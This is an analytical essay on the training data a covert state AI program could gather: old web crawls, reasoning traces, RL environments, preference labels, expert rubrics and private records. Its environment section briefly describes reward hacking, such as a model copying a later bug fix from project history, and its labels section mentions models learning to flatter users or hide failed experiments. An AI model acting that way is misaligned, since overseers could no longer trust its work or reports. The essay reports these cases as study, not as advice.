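Blocking does little to reduce the text available to a program that already holds an older copy. The older crawls contain some of what publishers now want to protect. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* describes an investigation by *The Atlantic*, which found millions of paywalled articles from major news organisations in the archive. Deleting them now would affect only a program that had not already downloaded them, and that program could still use the filtered collections that other groups have published.

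A secret program would spend less on licensing than a company does, because much of what a company buys is permission, which the program would do without. But some material was never online, such as a publisher's unscanned archive or a steady feed of new articles. The program would have to buy that material openly, steal it or go without.

An old copy of the web has the advantage of containing fewer machine-written pages. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so the 240 trillion tokens that Li's team drew from crawls before 2023 contain very little text from modern chatbots. Newer crawls contain more, and developers have to decide what to keep, which a program with the older text could avoid.

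### What a model misses when its text is out of date

A model trained on an old copy would lack information about events, software versions and research that appeared after the last crawl. The copy's age should affect the model's general abilities much less, since grammar, arithmetic and most of science don't change from year to year.

Developers' choices suggest that fresh text is not urgent. *OPEN-1B* (September 2026) used DCLM-Baseline, which has no pages newer than 2022, as one of its main sources. Even a much larger project, the Chinese model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), used no web crawl later than October 2025, six months before its release.

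The amount of new text at stake is also fairly small. The *FLUX* team got 50 billion tokens of high-quality English from one monthly crawl. About a third of the addresses in a crawl are new, so if new pages are as good as old ones, a year of monthly crawls adds about 200 billion tokens. That is a ninth of the tokens the Chinchilla rule recommends for a training run of 10^24 FLOP.

The program could fix the worst gaps with little extra computing by training the finished model a little longer on recent documents, or by giving it a stored library to search. Outdated data would matter most to a program trying to surpass existing models, since it would need current AI research. But if the agreement restricts research and its publication, as MIRI's draft would, the program will miss less new work.

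### Languages

The open collections in the table are all in English, and states with other languages have much less to work with. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German model whose developers started with a crawl of 2.3 billion pages and were left with 1.9 million, or 0.08%. *Manacá-1B* (2026) covers a Brazilian model trained on a deliberately small collection of 20 billion unique Portuguese tokens, about a hundredth of the Chinchilla requirement at the draft's limit. Such text is at least easy to gather. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes using Common Crawl's index to download only the Turkish pages from recent crawls.

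However, a latecomer wouldn't need to train mainly in its own language. It could train on English and add whatever text it had in its own language, as the German consortium did. That team raised German to 15% of the text in the second phase of training, and on the German tests Soofi S matched or beat every other European state-backed model in the comparison. Chinese developers also rely on English. The small Chinese model mentioned earlier was trained on five parts English to four parts Chinese.

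A state's own language might even give it a little text that its rivals lack, such as government records and court decisions. Such text can help an English-centred model too. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, Nvidia translated web pages from nine languages into English and added them to the model's training data. If little text exists in the state's language, its model may write clumsily in that language, but engineers who want it to write software or do research can work with it in English.

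## Reasoning traces and tasks that can be marked automatically

The web has many answers but much less of the reasoning behind them, because people tidy up their solutions before publishing them. A textbook gives the proof that worked and leaves out the failed attempts, and a programmer posts the repaired code without the wrong guesses that came before it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on an early reasoning model, human-written answers often omit the steps where the writer checks or reconsiders something. A model that only imitates such answers gets little practice at checking or reconsidering.

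Some reasoning does appear on the web. DeepSeek's pretraining text contained a lot of worked mathematics and code, and some of its web pages included answers that OpenAI's models had written. A program that used only text from before 2023, to avoid machine-written pages, would lose those answers.

A developer can get reasoning traces in two ways. First, it can have an existing reasoning model solve many problems, then train a new model on the traces it writes. This teacher can be a foreign company's closed model, which is harvesting, or an open-weight model running on the developer's own chips. Second, the developer can give its own model tasks that can be checked automatically and reinforce the attempts that succeed. This method needs no teacher, so a program that wants to surpass every existing model can also use it.

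### How a model learns from its own attempts

DeepSeek's method starts with a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question with a numerical answer. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each with reasoning and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. A program then gives each attempt a 1 if the final answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and nobody marks the reasoning. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct layout, which the example below leaves out.)

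The training software then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by calculating an "advantage":

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the group's average score and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far one update can go, and then moves on to new problems.

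| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (none) |

The model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, but a rare success has a large effect. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for the research group Epoch AI. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One said a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

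Hard tasks take a lot of computation. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success. With 128 attempts the chance is 92%, but the model has to write eight times as much. This would limit a program with few chips more than it limits a large company.

### DeepSeek's experiment

DeepSeek applied the method to the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches without being shown how.

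The experiment needed surprisingly few tasks. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Many of these tasks came from public sites. Programming contests often keep their tests private, so DeepSeek had an older model write new ones. DeepSeek then threw out tests that correct solutions failed and chose ones that caught incorrect solutions.

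The first model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. For the released version, DeepSeek had an improved model write several solutions to each problem and kept only correct and readable ones, which left about 600,000 reasoning traces. Based on DeepSeek's average lengths, these total roughly 4 billion tokens, or 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. The pretraining text for the same model was more than 3,000 times larger.

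DeepSeek concluded that hard questions, reliable marking and enough computation matter more than large-scale human annotation. However, the result also depended on the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which could already solve some competition problems, so the method had correct answers to reinforce from the start.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tried reinforcement learning on a much weaker starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model that could hardly do software tasks. Its average score on three tests rose only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Training it first on about 10,000 traces from a stronger model brought the score to 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%. That final stage took 24 older Nvidia chips about 46 hours. A latecomer state could avoid much of this difficulty by downloading a better starting model.

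### How many traces it takes to improve a model

After DeepSeek released its model, other groups used it and similar models to make open collections of reasoning traces. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) published 1.2 million traces in mathematics, code and science, after running more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose the questions and answers. Training on these traces raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 8% to 53%.

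In their earlier collections, the score rose from 13% with 17,000 traces to 25% with 114,000 and 39% with a million. The jump from 39% to 53% must have come mainly from better data, since the number of traces hardly changed. The number of questions can be much smaller than the number of traces, because the teacher can answer each question repeatedly. Guha and colleagues could get at least 16 times as many traces from a set of questions this way. They also tried many ways of filtering out bad answers, and none helped much.

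The work has since moved from exam questions to agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer jobs. Raoof and colleagues published 100,000 agent traces in June 2026. In November, *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) described RepoFactory, a system that generates software tasks. Its developers used 10,947 traces to train a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of which are active on each token.

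| Project | Traces | Test | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | 1.2 million | 2025 AIME | 8% | 53% |
| Raoof and colleagues | 100,000 | Average of seven agent tests | 22.8% | 44.8% |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | 10,947 | NL2Repo (writing whole software projects) | 23.8% | 46.4% |

The need for traces has fallen more slowly than the table shows. The newest traces are long, with a median of 64 turns, and NL2Repo tests almost exactly the job that RepoFactory's tasks train models to do. On four other tests of software and command-line work, the model gained 1.3 to 6.8 points.

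The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the number of traces. Raoof and colleagues made a training set of 10,000 traces from each of 95 sources of tasks. The resulting models scored from 0% to 32% on a test of repairing bugs in real software. RepoFactory's developers trained their 35-billion-parameter model separately on six older open collections, using the same teacher and 11,000 traces for each. None of the six raised the model's NL2Repo score by more than 1.4 points, and five made it worse at repairing bugs.

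The developers had an interest in making rival collections look weak, but their result should still worry anyone who plans to download open traces and train on them. One of the six, SWE-smith, was the best of the 95 sources for the small model that Raoof's team used, but training on it lowered the newer model's bug-repair score from 65.8% to 59.4%. Open collections probably become less useful as base models improve, so a secret program would have to keep finding or making harder tasks.

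The state would not necessarily need the strongest model as a teacher. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst, although it was the strongest of the five on their tests. The best was GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model. Guha and colleagues also found that a weaker model taught better than DeepSeek-R1.

### What a training environment contains

A mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer, but a task for an agent also needs an environment to work in. For a bug repair, the environment contains the project's code as it stood before the repair, an operating system and the necessary tools. The task adds an instruction and tests that fail until the model has fixed the bug. Coding environments often contain only one task each.

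Environments for office work imitate websites and programs. Barber and Denain give the examples of a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates, and a copy of Excel, where it must build a table of revenue by region. One copy can support hundreds of tasks.

Longer tasks need bigger environments. In RepoFactory's environments, the model receives a written description of an existing program and must write all of it from scratch, without seeing the original. Its version has to pass the original's tests. The original projects have a median of 26 source files and 4,200 lines of code, which would probably take a programmer at least several days to write.

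Marking is the hard part. Models under training find ways to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may search the project's history for a later version in which somebody has already fixed it. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to such cheating as the most important quality of an environment, and one said it takes "many many iterations" to achieve. An environment that allows cheating can be worse than none, because the model learns to cheat instead of learning to do the task.

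### Who builds environments and what they cost

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, counts more than 35 companies set up to sell environments. Older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Mercor and Surge, now sell them too. AI developers also build their own, partly to keep their training priorities secret. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers now do "substantially more" of this. Software companies can help build environments around their own products.

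Some of the builders are tiny. Halluminate has nine people and sells simulated finance work to four leading American developers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). It says its annualised revenue is in the mid eight figures, so around $50 million. Investors are keen on the business. Bespoke Labs raised $40 million, some of it from insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Plato raised $16 million to build simulated offices (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

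Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a very complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. SemiAnalysis reports that a simple copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. A good copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Buyers who want exclusive use pay four or five times the normal price.

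Estimates of total spending differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on environments for coding and computer use. Both could be right, because the first figure was a plan and the second covers only some suppliers. Wing is an investor in Bespoke Labs. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer says that Mercor's annualised revenue grew from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months, but that revenue comes from everything Mercor sells.

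These are large sums for startups, but a government could afford as many tasks as a hidden cluster could use. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computation per task during reinforcement learning. If an hour on an H100 chip costs about $2, that is 1,200 chip-hours. A thousand hidden H100s doing nothing else could therefore process about 7,300 tasks in a year. At the usual prices, those tasks would cost between $1.5 million and $15 million, while the chips would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price.

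The $2,400 figure is only one company's estimate. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the same chips could use 73,000 tasks, which at the highest prices would cost more than the cluster. In either case, the cost is unlikely to stop the program, although buying tasks from foreign suppliers would leave records.

### How far AI models can build environments

A secret program can make software tasks from public bug reports and repairs instead of buying them. These records, together with the tests that confirm a repair, supply most of what a task needs. The laborious part is getting old code to run again with the right versions of the software it depends on, and AI agents now do much of that.

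In *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used three agents to produce 100,000 verified tasks from 6 million proposed code changes in 5,200 projects. One agent set up the software, another wrote tests and a third wrote the problem description. Several Chinese developers have similar systems. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes agents that rebuild projects automatically because doing it by hand took too long.

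The system in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) at first built a working coding environment in only 16.5% of cases. Bug descriptions were often vague or didn't match the final repair, and environments that had never run the intended tests sometimes passed simple checks. Better tools for installing software and starting tests raised the success rate to 57.2%, and the developers built more than 100,000 environments in 12 programming languages.

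RepoFactory checks that the original program gets full marks in each environment and that an empty workspace gets none. If either check fails, an AI model reads the error report and tries to repair the environment. In a trial on 500 projects, allowing up to three repairs per environment increased the number of working environments from 169 to 347.

The model then revises each working task to make it more valuable, by adding code or making the parts of the program depend more on one another. It doesn't have to attempt the task while revising it, which saves a lot of computation. Without these revisions, the trained model scored 41.3% on NL2Repo instead of 46.4%.

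An open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Max, built all the environments and wrote the traces. A latecomer state could download that model and run the whole process on its own hidden chips. RepoFactory lists its data as open too, so the state could start with the 10,159 existing environments. Performance was still rising when all 5,577 environments that yielded usable traces had been used.

These methods leave big gaps. RepoFactory covers mainly Python and excludes projects that need outside services, graphical interfaces or special hardware. Office work has no equivalent of GitHub, where the problem, solution and tests are already together. AI models can write copies of office software quickly, but one researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the copies on sale are too buggy to be useful.

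### Whether a lack of environments would hold a program back

The argument that data limits a secret AI project is stronger for environments than for web text. Frontier developers clearly need environments, and they keep the best ones private. Even companies that give away their models say little about how they trained them. Raoof and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's report on its V4 model has only two paragraphs on training data in more than 50 pages.

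A state also can't quickly buy good management. "Maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck," one founder told Barber and Denain. Finding experts was fairly easy, but checking their work was hard, and some contractors might have a chatbot do it. A secret program would face the same problem with fewer people, and it couldn't advertise for experienced managers.

Current test scores partly fit this argument. Qwen3.8-Max, the best open-weight model in the comparison, nearly matches Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 (86.6% against 89.1%) but is well behind on NL2Repo, which tests building whole projects (55.9% against 75.3%). Better private environments could explain the larger gap on NL2Repo, but so could a better base model or more computation, and outsiders can't separate these causes. Closed developers also don't all have the same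 lead, since Qwen3.8-Max comes within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on NL2Repo.

Some tasks cannot be marked automatically. Tests can confirm that code runs, but not that its design is sensible. DeepSeek had no reliable automatic marker for tasks such as writing, so it used human annotation there and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because a model that trains for longer against an AI judge may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Every developer faces this problem, so it gives the other parties an advantage only if they have something better to use, such as large numbers of expert judgements.

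The case that a shortage of environments would limit training looks weak for coding. Several groups have each made at least 10,000 environments from public code and published their methods. A state could also have its own engineers build them. If each engineer built and checked one task every two days, a hundred engineers would produce about 12,500 a year, more than a thousand H100s could use in that time at the estimated compute per task. The engineers wouldn't need to be AI researchers, because building environments mostly takes ordinary engineering skills. Task writers would need knowledge of the subject and long experience of using AI models. Environments for office work and other fields without public records would take longer to build.

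The problem would hardly affect an established state, since it could keep copies of its companies' environments. Developers in both China and the United States build large numbers of environments. The copies would also remain useful for a while, because a task can be used for training until the model can solve it reliably.

Matching today's best models is harder for a latecomer, but it can start from a downloaded model such as Qwen3.8-Max, which has already been trained in its developers' private environments. Closing the remaining gap would probably delay the state by months for coding. The delay could be longer for office work, since the state would have to build the simulated workplaces itself. Scher suggests keeping the best environments from spreading, but expects this to delay a secret project only at first.

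The latecomer's inexperience may be a bigger obstacle than its lack of tasks. One founder told Barber and Denain that even trailing companies often prefer to train on finished traces, because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. A program that did the same could get close to the model that produced the traces, but would have trouble overtaking it. RepoFactory's trained model is still 9.5 points behind Qwen3.8-Max on NL2Repo.

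To surpass every existing model, the program needs tasks at the edge of what its own model can do. Public code still offers plenty of them. Qwen3.8-Max fully solved RepoFactory's tasks in only 13% to 23% of its attempts, depending on the tasks' size, so a model of similar strength still has a lot to learn from them. As the model improves, the program will need harder tasks that a machine can still mark.

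Some AI research tasks can be marked automatically. In one existing task, the model has to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the result can be marked by timing the run. No human expert has to know the best answer in advance. However, each attempt requires a training run, and a program with a few thousand hidden chips could not repeat these very often.

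## Human preference labels, expert work and specialist records

Software can't tell whether a legal opinion is sound or whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Developers therefore pay people to compare a model's answers, write better ones and explain what a good one contains. They also train on private records, such as hospital files and logs from their own products. A state can't simply download most of this material, so a lack of it seems more likely than a lack of web text to hold back a secret AI project.

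### How a preference label trains a model

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers. The main model then learns by trial and error from these scores, which replace the ones and zeros that a program gives for checkable tasks.

Developers usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things that people have compared in pairs. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

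P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a and b are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and it is 50% when they are equal.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that a person would choose A. If the labeller does choose A, the training software raises A's score a little and lowers B's. If the labeller chooses B, which had only a 27% chance, the software lowers A's score and raises B's, with adjustments 2.7 times as large. After many thousands of labels, the reward model can score answers that nobody has judged.

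*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, also describes a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on the pairs themselves and needs no reward model. It often works well, though a carefully tuned version of the full method can do better on harder problems. A latecomer with few experienced staff would probably start with the simpler method.

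### How many labels developers have used

Early preference datasets were modest in size. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the total was roughly between 200,000 and 1.2 million. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023. In 2025 DeepSeek trained the reward model for R1's helpfulness on only 66,000 pairs of answers and used an AI model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge them. Leading American developers now rarely publish such figures.

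Nathan Lambert, a researcher who wrote a textbook on the method, estimates that a human comparison costs from $1 to more than $10. At $10 each, Llama 2's labels would have cost $14 million, less than half the price of a thousand H100 chips. If each comparison took five minutes, about 60 people could have made all of them in a year, and a government could recruit that many without advertising.

A program could also get by with fewer labels. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) points out that developers usually pick at random which pairs of responses labellers compare, and that on a small budget many of these comparisons are redundant. Labellers can make better use of their time by comparing pairs whose outcome the reward model can't yet predict.

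Some preference labels are free. Anthropic published about 170,000 human comparisons in 2022, and Stanford researchers extracted 385,000 more from votes on Reddit. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 collection adds more than 40,000 human comparisons under a licence that allows commercial use. UltraFeedback, also open, contains answers to 64,000 prompts with scores from GPT-4. However, most of the older collections compare answers from models that are now far behind, and a reward model trained on them may not be able to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one.

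### AI judges in place of people

The main substitute for human labels is to have an AI model make the comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, is the best-known version. Its developers wrote a list of principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone do harm. The model criticises its own answers against these principles, rewrites them, and then trains on the rewritten answers. Next, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that follows the principles better. The reward model is trained on the judge's choices as it would be on human labels.

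On everyday tasks, AI labels work about as well as human ones. A Google team compared the two in 2023. People preferred summaries from a model trained on human labels to a baseline model's summaries 73% of the time. For a model trained on AI labels, the figure was 71%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 64% and 63%. The team estimated that an AI label cost about 6 cents and a human one 67 cents, and AI models have become much cheaper since then. Two later reviews, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), also conclude that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue.

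The evidence is weaker for difficult professional work, where the AI judge may be unable to identify the right answer. The 2025 review describes human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the reverse. People are inconsistent, but many of their errors cancel out over thousands of labels. An AI judge's errors are more consistent, so if it wrongly favours long answers, for example, collecting more of its labels won't help. Researchers have worked on correcting such biases by combining many AI labels with a small number of careful human ones. A secret program would therefore still benefit from some human judgements, but probably thousands rather than millions.

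### Whether a secret program needs preference labels

Companies do much of this labelling to make a chatbot that the public finds polite, clear and pleasant, and that won't help people hurt themselves or anyone else. A secret program might have only a few hundred users, mostly engineers, who would put up with a blunt or long-winded assistant.

Developers can also do safety training separately from training in general skills. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers trained from the same pretrained model. One learned general skills through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the other learned the principles the final model should follow. The developers then distilled both teachers into the final model. A state that didn't care about those principles could presumably leave out the second teacher and its training data.

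A secret program would still need some post-training data. A freshly pretrained model tends to continue a text instead of following instructions, and DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone can leave a model's reasoning hard to read. The program's developers would also want its AI agents to report honestly, since an agent that hid a failed experiment could waste weeks of scarce computing time.

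Preference labels are a poor way to make a model honest. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that human judges make simple mistakes and disagree, and that training for human approval can teach a model to flatter its users instead of telling them the truth. Companies with millions of labels still haven't found a way to ensure that a powerful model does as it is told. A government might worry about this even more than a company would, but a lack of labels wouldn't put its secret program at much of a disadvantage.

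A latecomer state could avoid most of this work by downloading an open-weight model that already follows instructions. An established state could copy its companies' labels and reward models. Preference labels are useful, but I don't think a lack of them would delay either state for long.

### What experts produce

Expert work is harder to replace. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer, identified as Katya, who found a job through Mercor after AI had taken over much of her old one. She joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and then listed in detail what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the results.

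The list is a marking guide, which lets an AI judge mark work that has no automatic test. For a lawyer's question about a contract, the guide might give three points for saying that one side has unlimited liability and two for naming the country whose law applies. It might also take away two points for citing a case that doesn't exist. An answer that mentions the liability but leaves out the applicable law gets three points out of five, or a reward of 0.6. The model can use these rewards to practise on the question by trial and error, as it would on a coding task. The expert writes the guide once, and the judge can use it to mark thousands of attempts.

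Experts also demonstrate whole jobs. 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) describes how Handshake, an American recruitment company for students, moved into this business. Its experts work in training environments, which are copies of their usual surroundings with the same files and software, and design tasks and marking standards for them. The article's example is a petroleum engineer, who combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Unlike a programmer, the engineer leaves almost no public record of this work.

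### The market for expert work

Mercor, which began as a recruitment company in 2023, earned $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of that came from companies that build AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Mercor paid about two thirds of it to contractors. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a news report based on a financial document. Handshake's AI business grew from nothing to about $1 billion a year in little more than a year, and 60% to 70% of that goes to the experts.

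Investors expect the business to keep growing. Foody (2026), who runs Mercor, announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody also says that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. Only about 30,000 professionals are active each week, according to Mercor figures reported by 凤凰网.

Pay varies widely, even for the same kind of work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that different platforms were advertising in early December 2026:

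| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 | $37 |
| Law | $141 | $20 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 | $18 |
| Software and IT | $110 | $30 |

These are advertised rates, compiled by a job board with an interest in making the work look attractive. Some of the gap exists because platforms recruit in different countries. Individual offers can be much higher than the medians. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour.

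The industry looks smaller when measured in hours than in revenue. Two thirds of Mercor's revenue for the half-year is about $410 million. At $90 an hour, the median rate AITraining.jobs gives for mathematics and science work open to Americans, that would buy 4.5 million hours, or the full-time work of about 4,500 people. At $50 an hour, it would buy the work of about 8,200 people. Handshake would add another 3,000 to 4,000 people at $90 an hour. Several competing developers share those hours, so one developer's share from these two suppliers may be no more than a few thousand full-time workers.

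### What a state could do with its own employees

Many governments already employ far more professionals than that, including doctors in public hospitals, lawyers in ministries, engineers in state-owned companies and scientists in national laboratories. A government could assign some of them to write questions and marking guides on ordinary salaries. They wouldn't all have to know what the work was for. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training and referred only to "the client". Still, moving thousands of professionals into new jobs might attract attention.

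A state would find it harder to match the quality and range of what companies buy. Mercor can choose from a very large pool and drop people whose work is poor, whereas a ministry that has to lend out fifty lawyers may not send its best. Careless marking guides also make reward hacking more likely. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States alone, each with tasks on which nobody has yet tested AI models. A small latecomer may have no specialists in some of these fields.

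But a secret program doesn't need a model that can do 800 jobs. If the state wants AI that can write software and do AI research, it mostly needs programmers and scientists, and programming is the field with the most public data and the best automatic tests. Gaps in accounting or advertising would hardly matter unless the state wanted to automate its whole economy, and it would then struggle to keep the model secret anyway.

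Some states can buy from abroad today. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and is looking for customers there, including Chinese AI developers. An agreement could close this market to undeclared buyers, but buyers would keep any marking guides they bought before it took effect. Suppliers can also lose control of the material they hold. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security attack in March 2026.

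Expert work probably matters most to a program that wants to overtake every existing model. Handshake's chief executive says that each generation of models needs more complex tasks than the last, and therefore better experts. At some point the tasks exceed the experts' ability. Ziosi and colleagues note that even specialists struggle to spot an error in an advanced proof or a vulnerability in a large codebase. Researchers are trying to get around this by having people and AI models judge difficult work together. The experts best able to judge new AI research mostly work for the leading developers. An established state could draw on those developers, but a latecomer couldn't. This is a shortage of people as much as of data, and money alone wouldn't fix it quickly.

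### Records that institutions keep to themselves

Institutions also hold large amounts of material they produced for their own purposes. A state willing to break a treaty can probably order its own hospitals, companies and agencies to hand over their files. The material it gets depends on what its economy has produced.

| Records | Established state | Latecomer state |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records and scans | Large collections, often split among many owners | Its own population's, sometimes in one national system |
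| Industrial records, such as maintenance logs and well data | Most industries | Only the industries it has |
| Unpublished scientific results | Many laboratories | Few laboratories |
| Military and intelligence records | Its own | Its own, usually fewer |
| Internal records of AI research | Its companies' files | Almost none |
| Logs of people using AI products | Its companies' files | Public samples, plus any domestic service |

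A latecomer could have better records than its rivals in a few areas. A country with a large state oil company has the records of decisions about wells that Handshake's experts are trying to recreate, and a small country with a single national health service may have better-organised patient files than a large one with thousands of private hospitals. These records would need a lot of cleaning before anyone could train on them, and they show what people decided more often than why.

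Military and intelligence records, which no foreign developer has, would be valuable for military uses of AI but would do less for a model's general ability. Intelligence agencies may also hold many intercepted conversations, but these, like other private messages, would probably teach a model little.

For a program that is building a model to improve AI, the most relevant records are the internal ones from AI research. They include code changes, experimental results and notes on ideas that failed, whereas published papers mostly describe what worked. A model trained on the full history might learn to choose better experiments. Even if it didn't, the program's engineers could read the files and avoid repeating old mistakes. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these records would help, but a latecomer would have to do without them or build its own by running experiments on scarce chips.

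### What happens when a model never sees a subject

Researchers have studied a more extreme case than missing records by removing whole subjects from the training text of open-weight models to make them safer. Their results also give some idea of what a program would lose if it couldn't get data on a subject.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents about a sensitive area of biology. Their stricter filter, a list of keywords, removed 8% to 9% of all documents. On the more demanding of two tests of that subject, the filtered models scored no better than random guessing, while their general knowledge seemed unaffected. Even after further training on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, the filtered models knew much less about it than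 the unfiltered model.

More computation doesn't seem to make up for the missing text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed individual medical words and phrases, it did only as well as one trained with a seven-thousandth. The gap grew with model size. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, so they had not inferred the missing facts from the biology they had learned.

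A third experiment, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), seems to point the other way. Glarou and Jaggi also removed medical documents, then measured how much medical text would bring a filtered model back to the level of an unfiltered one. A model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. They could raise the amount needed to 2.1 million tokens by also training the model to predict medical text badly, but that is still only a few megabytes.

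The studies measured different things, which probably explains most of the disagreement. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as restored once it predicted the text of medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did. A model can get much better at this by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which doesn't take many examples. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which a model can answer only if it has learned the particular facts. A little extra training might therefore produce a model that sounds like a doctor without knowing much medicine. The models also differed in size and subject, so the studies don't show exactly how much text it takes to restore real competence. All the models tested were far smaller than frontier models.

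A program that obtained specialist records after pretraining could store them in a library for the model to search, which would be easier than retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. A searchable library works for looking up facts, but probably less well for skills that take long practice.

These experiments also overstate the problem for a secret program. The researchers removed nearly everything on a subject, including textbooks and encyclopaedia articles, which the program would still have. A model trained on the public medical literature but no patient files knows a great deal of medicine. It lacks only unpublished material, which for most subjects is a much smaller loss.

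The exception is a subject on which most of the important knowledge is secret. Caputo proposed two ways to control such sensitive data. Developers could be required to report when they train on it, or a government or trusted body could hold it and admit only vetted researchers. The reporting rule would do nothing about a hidden run. Controlled access could keep the data from a foreign program, but not from the government that holds it.

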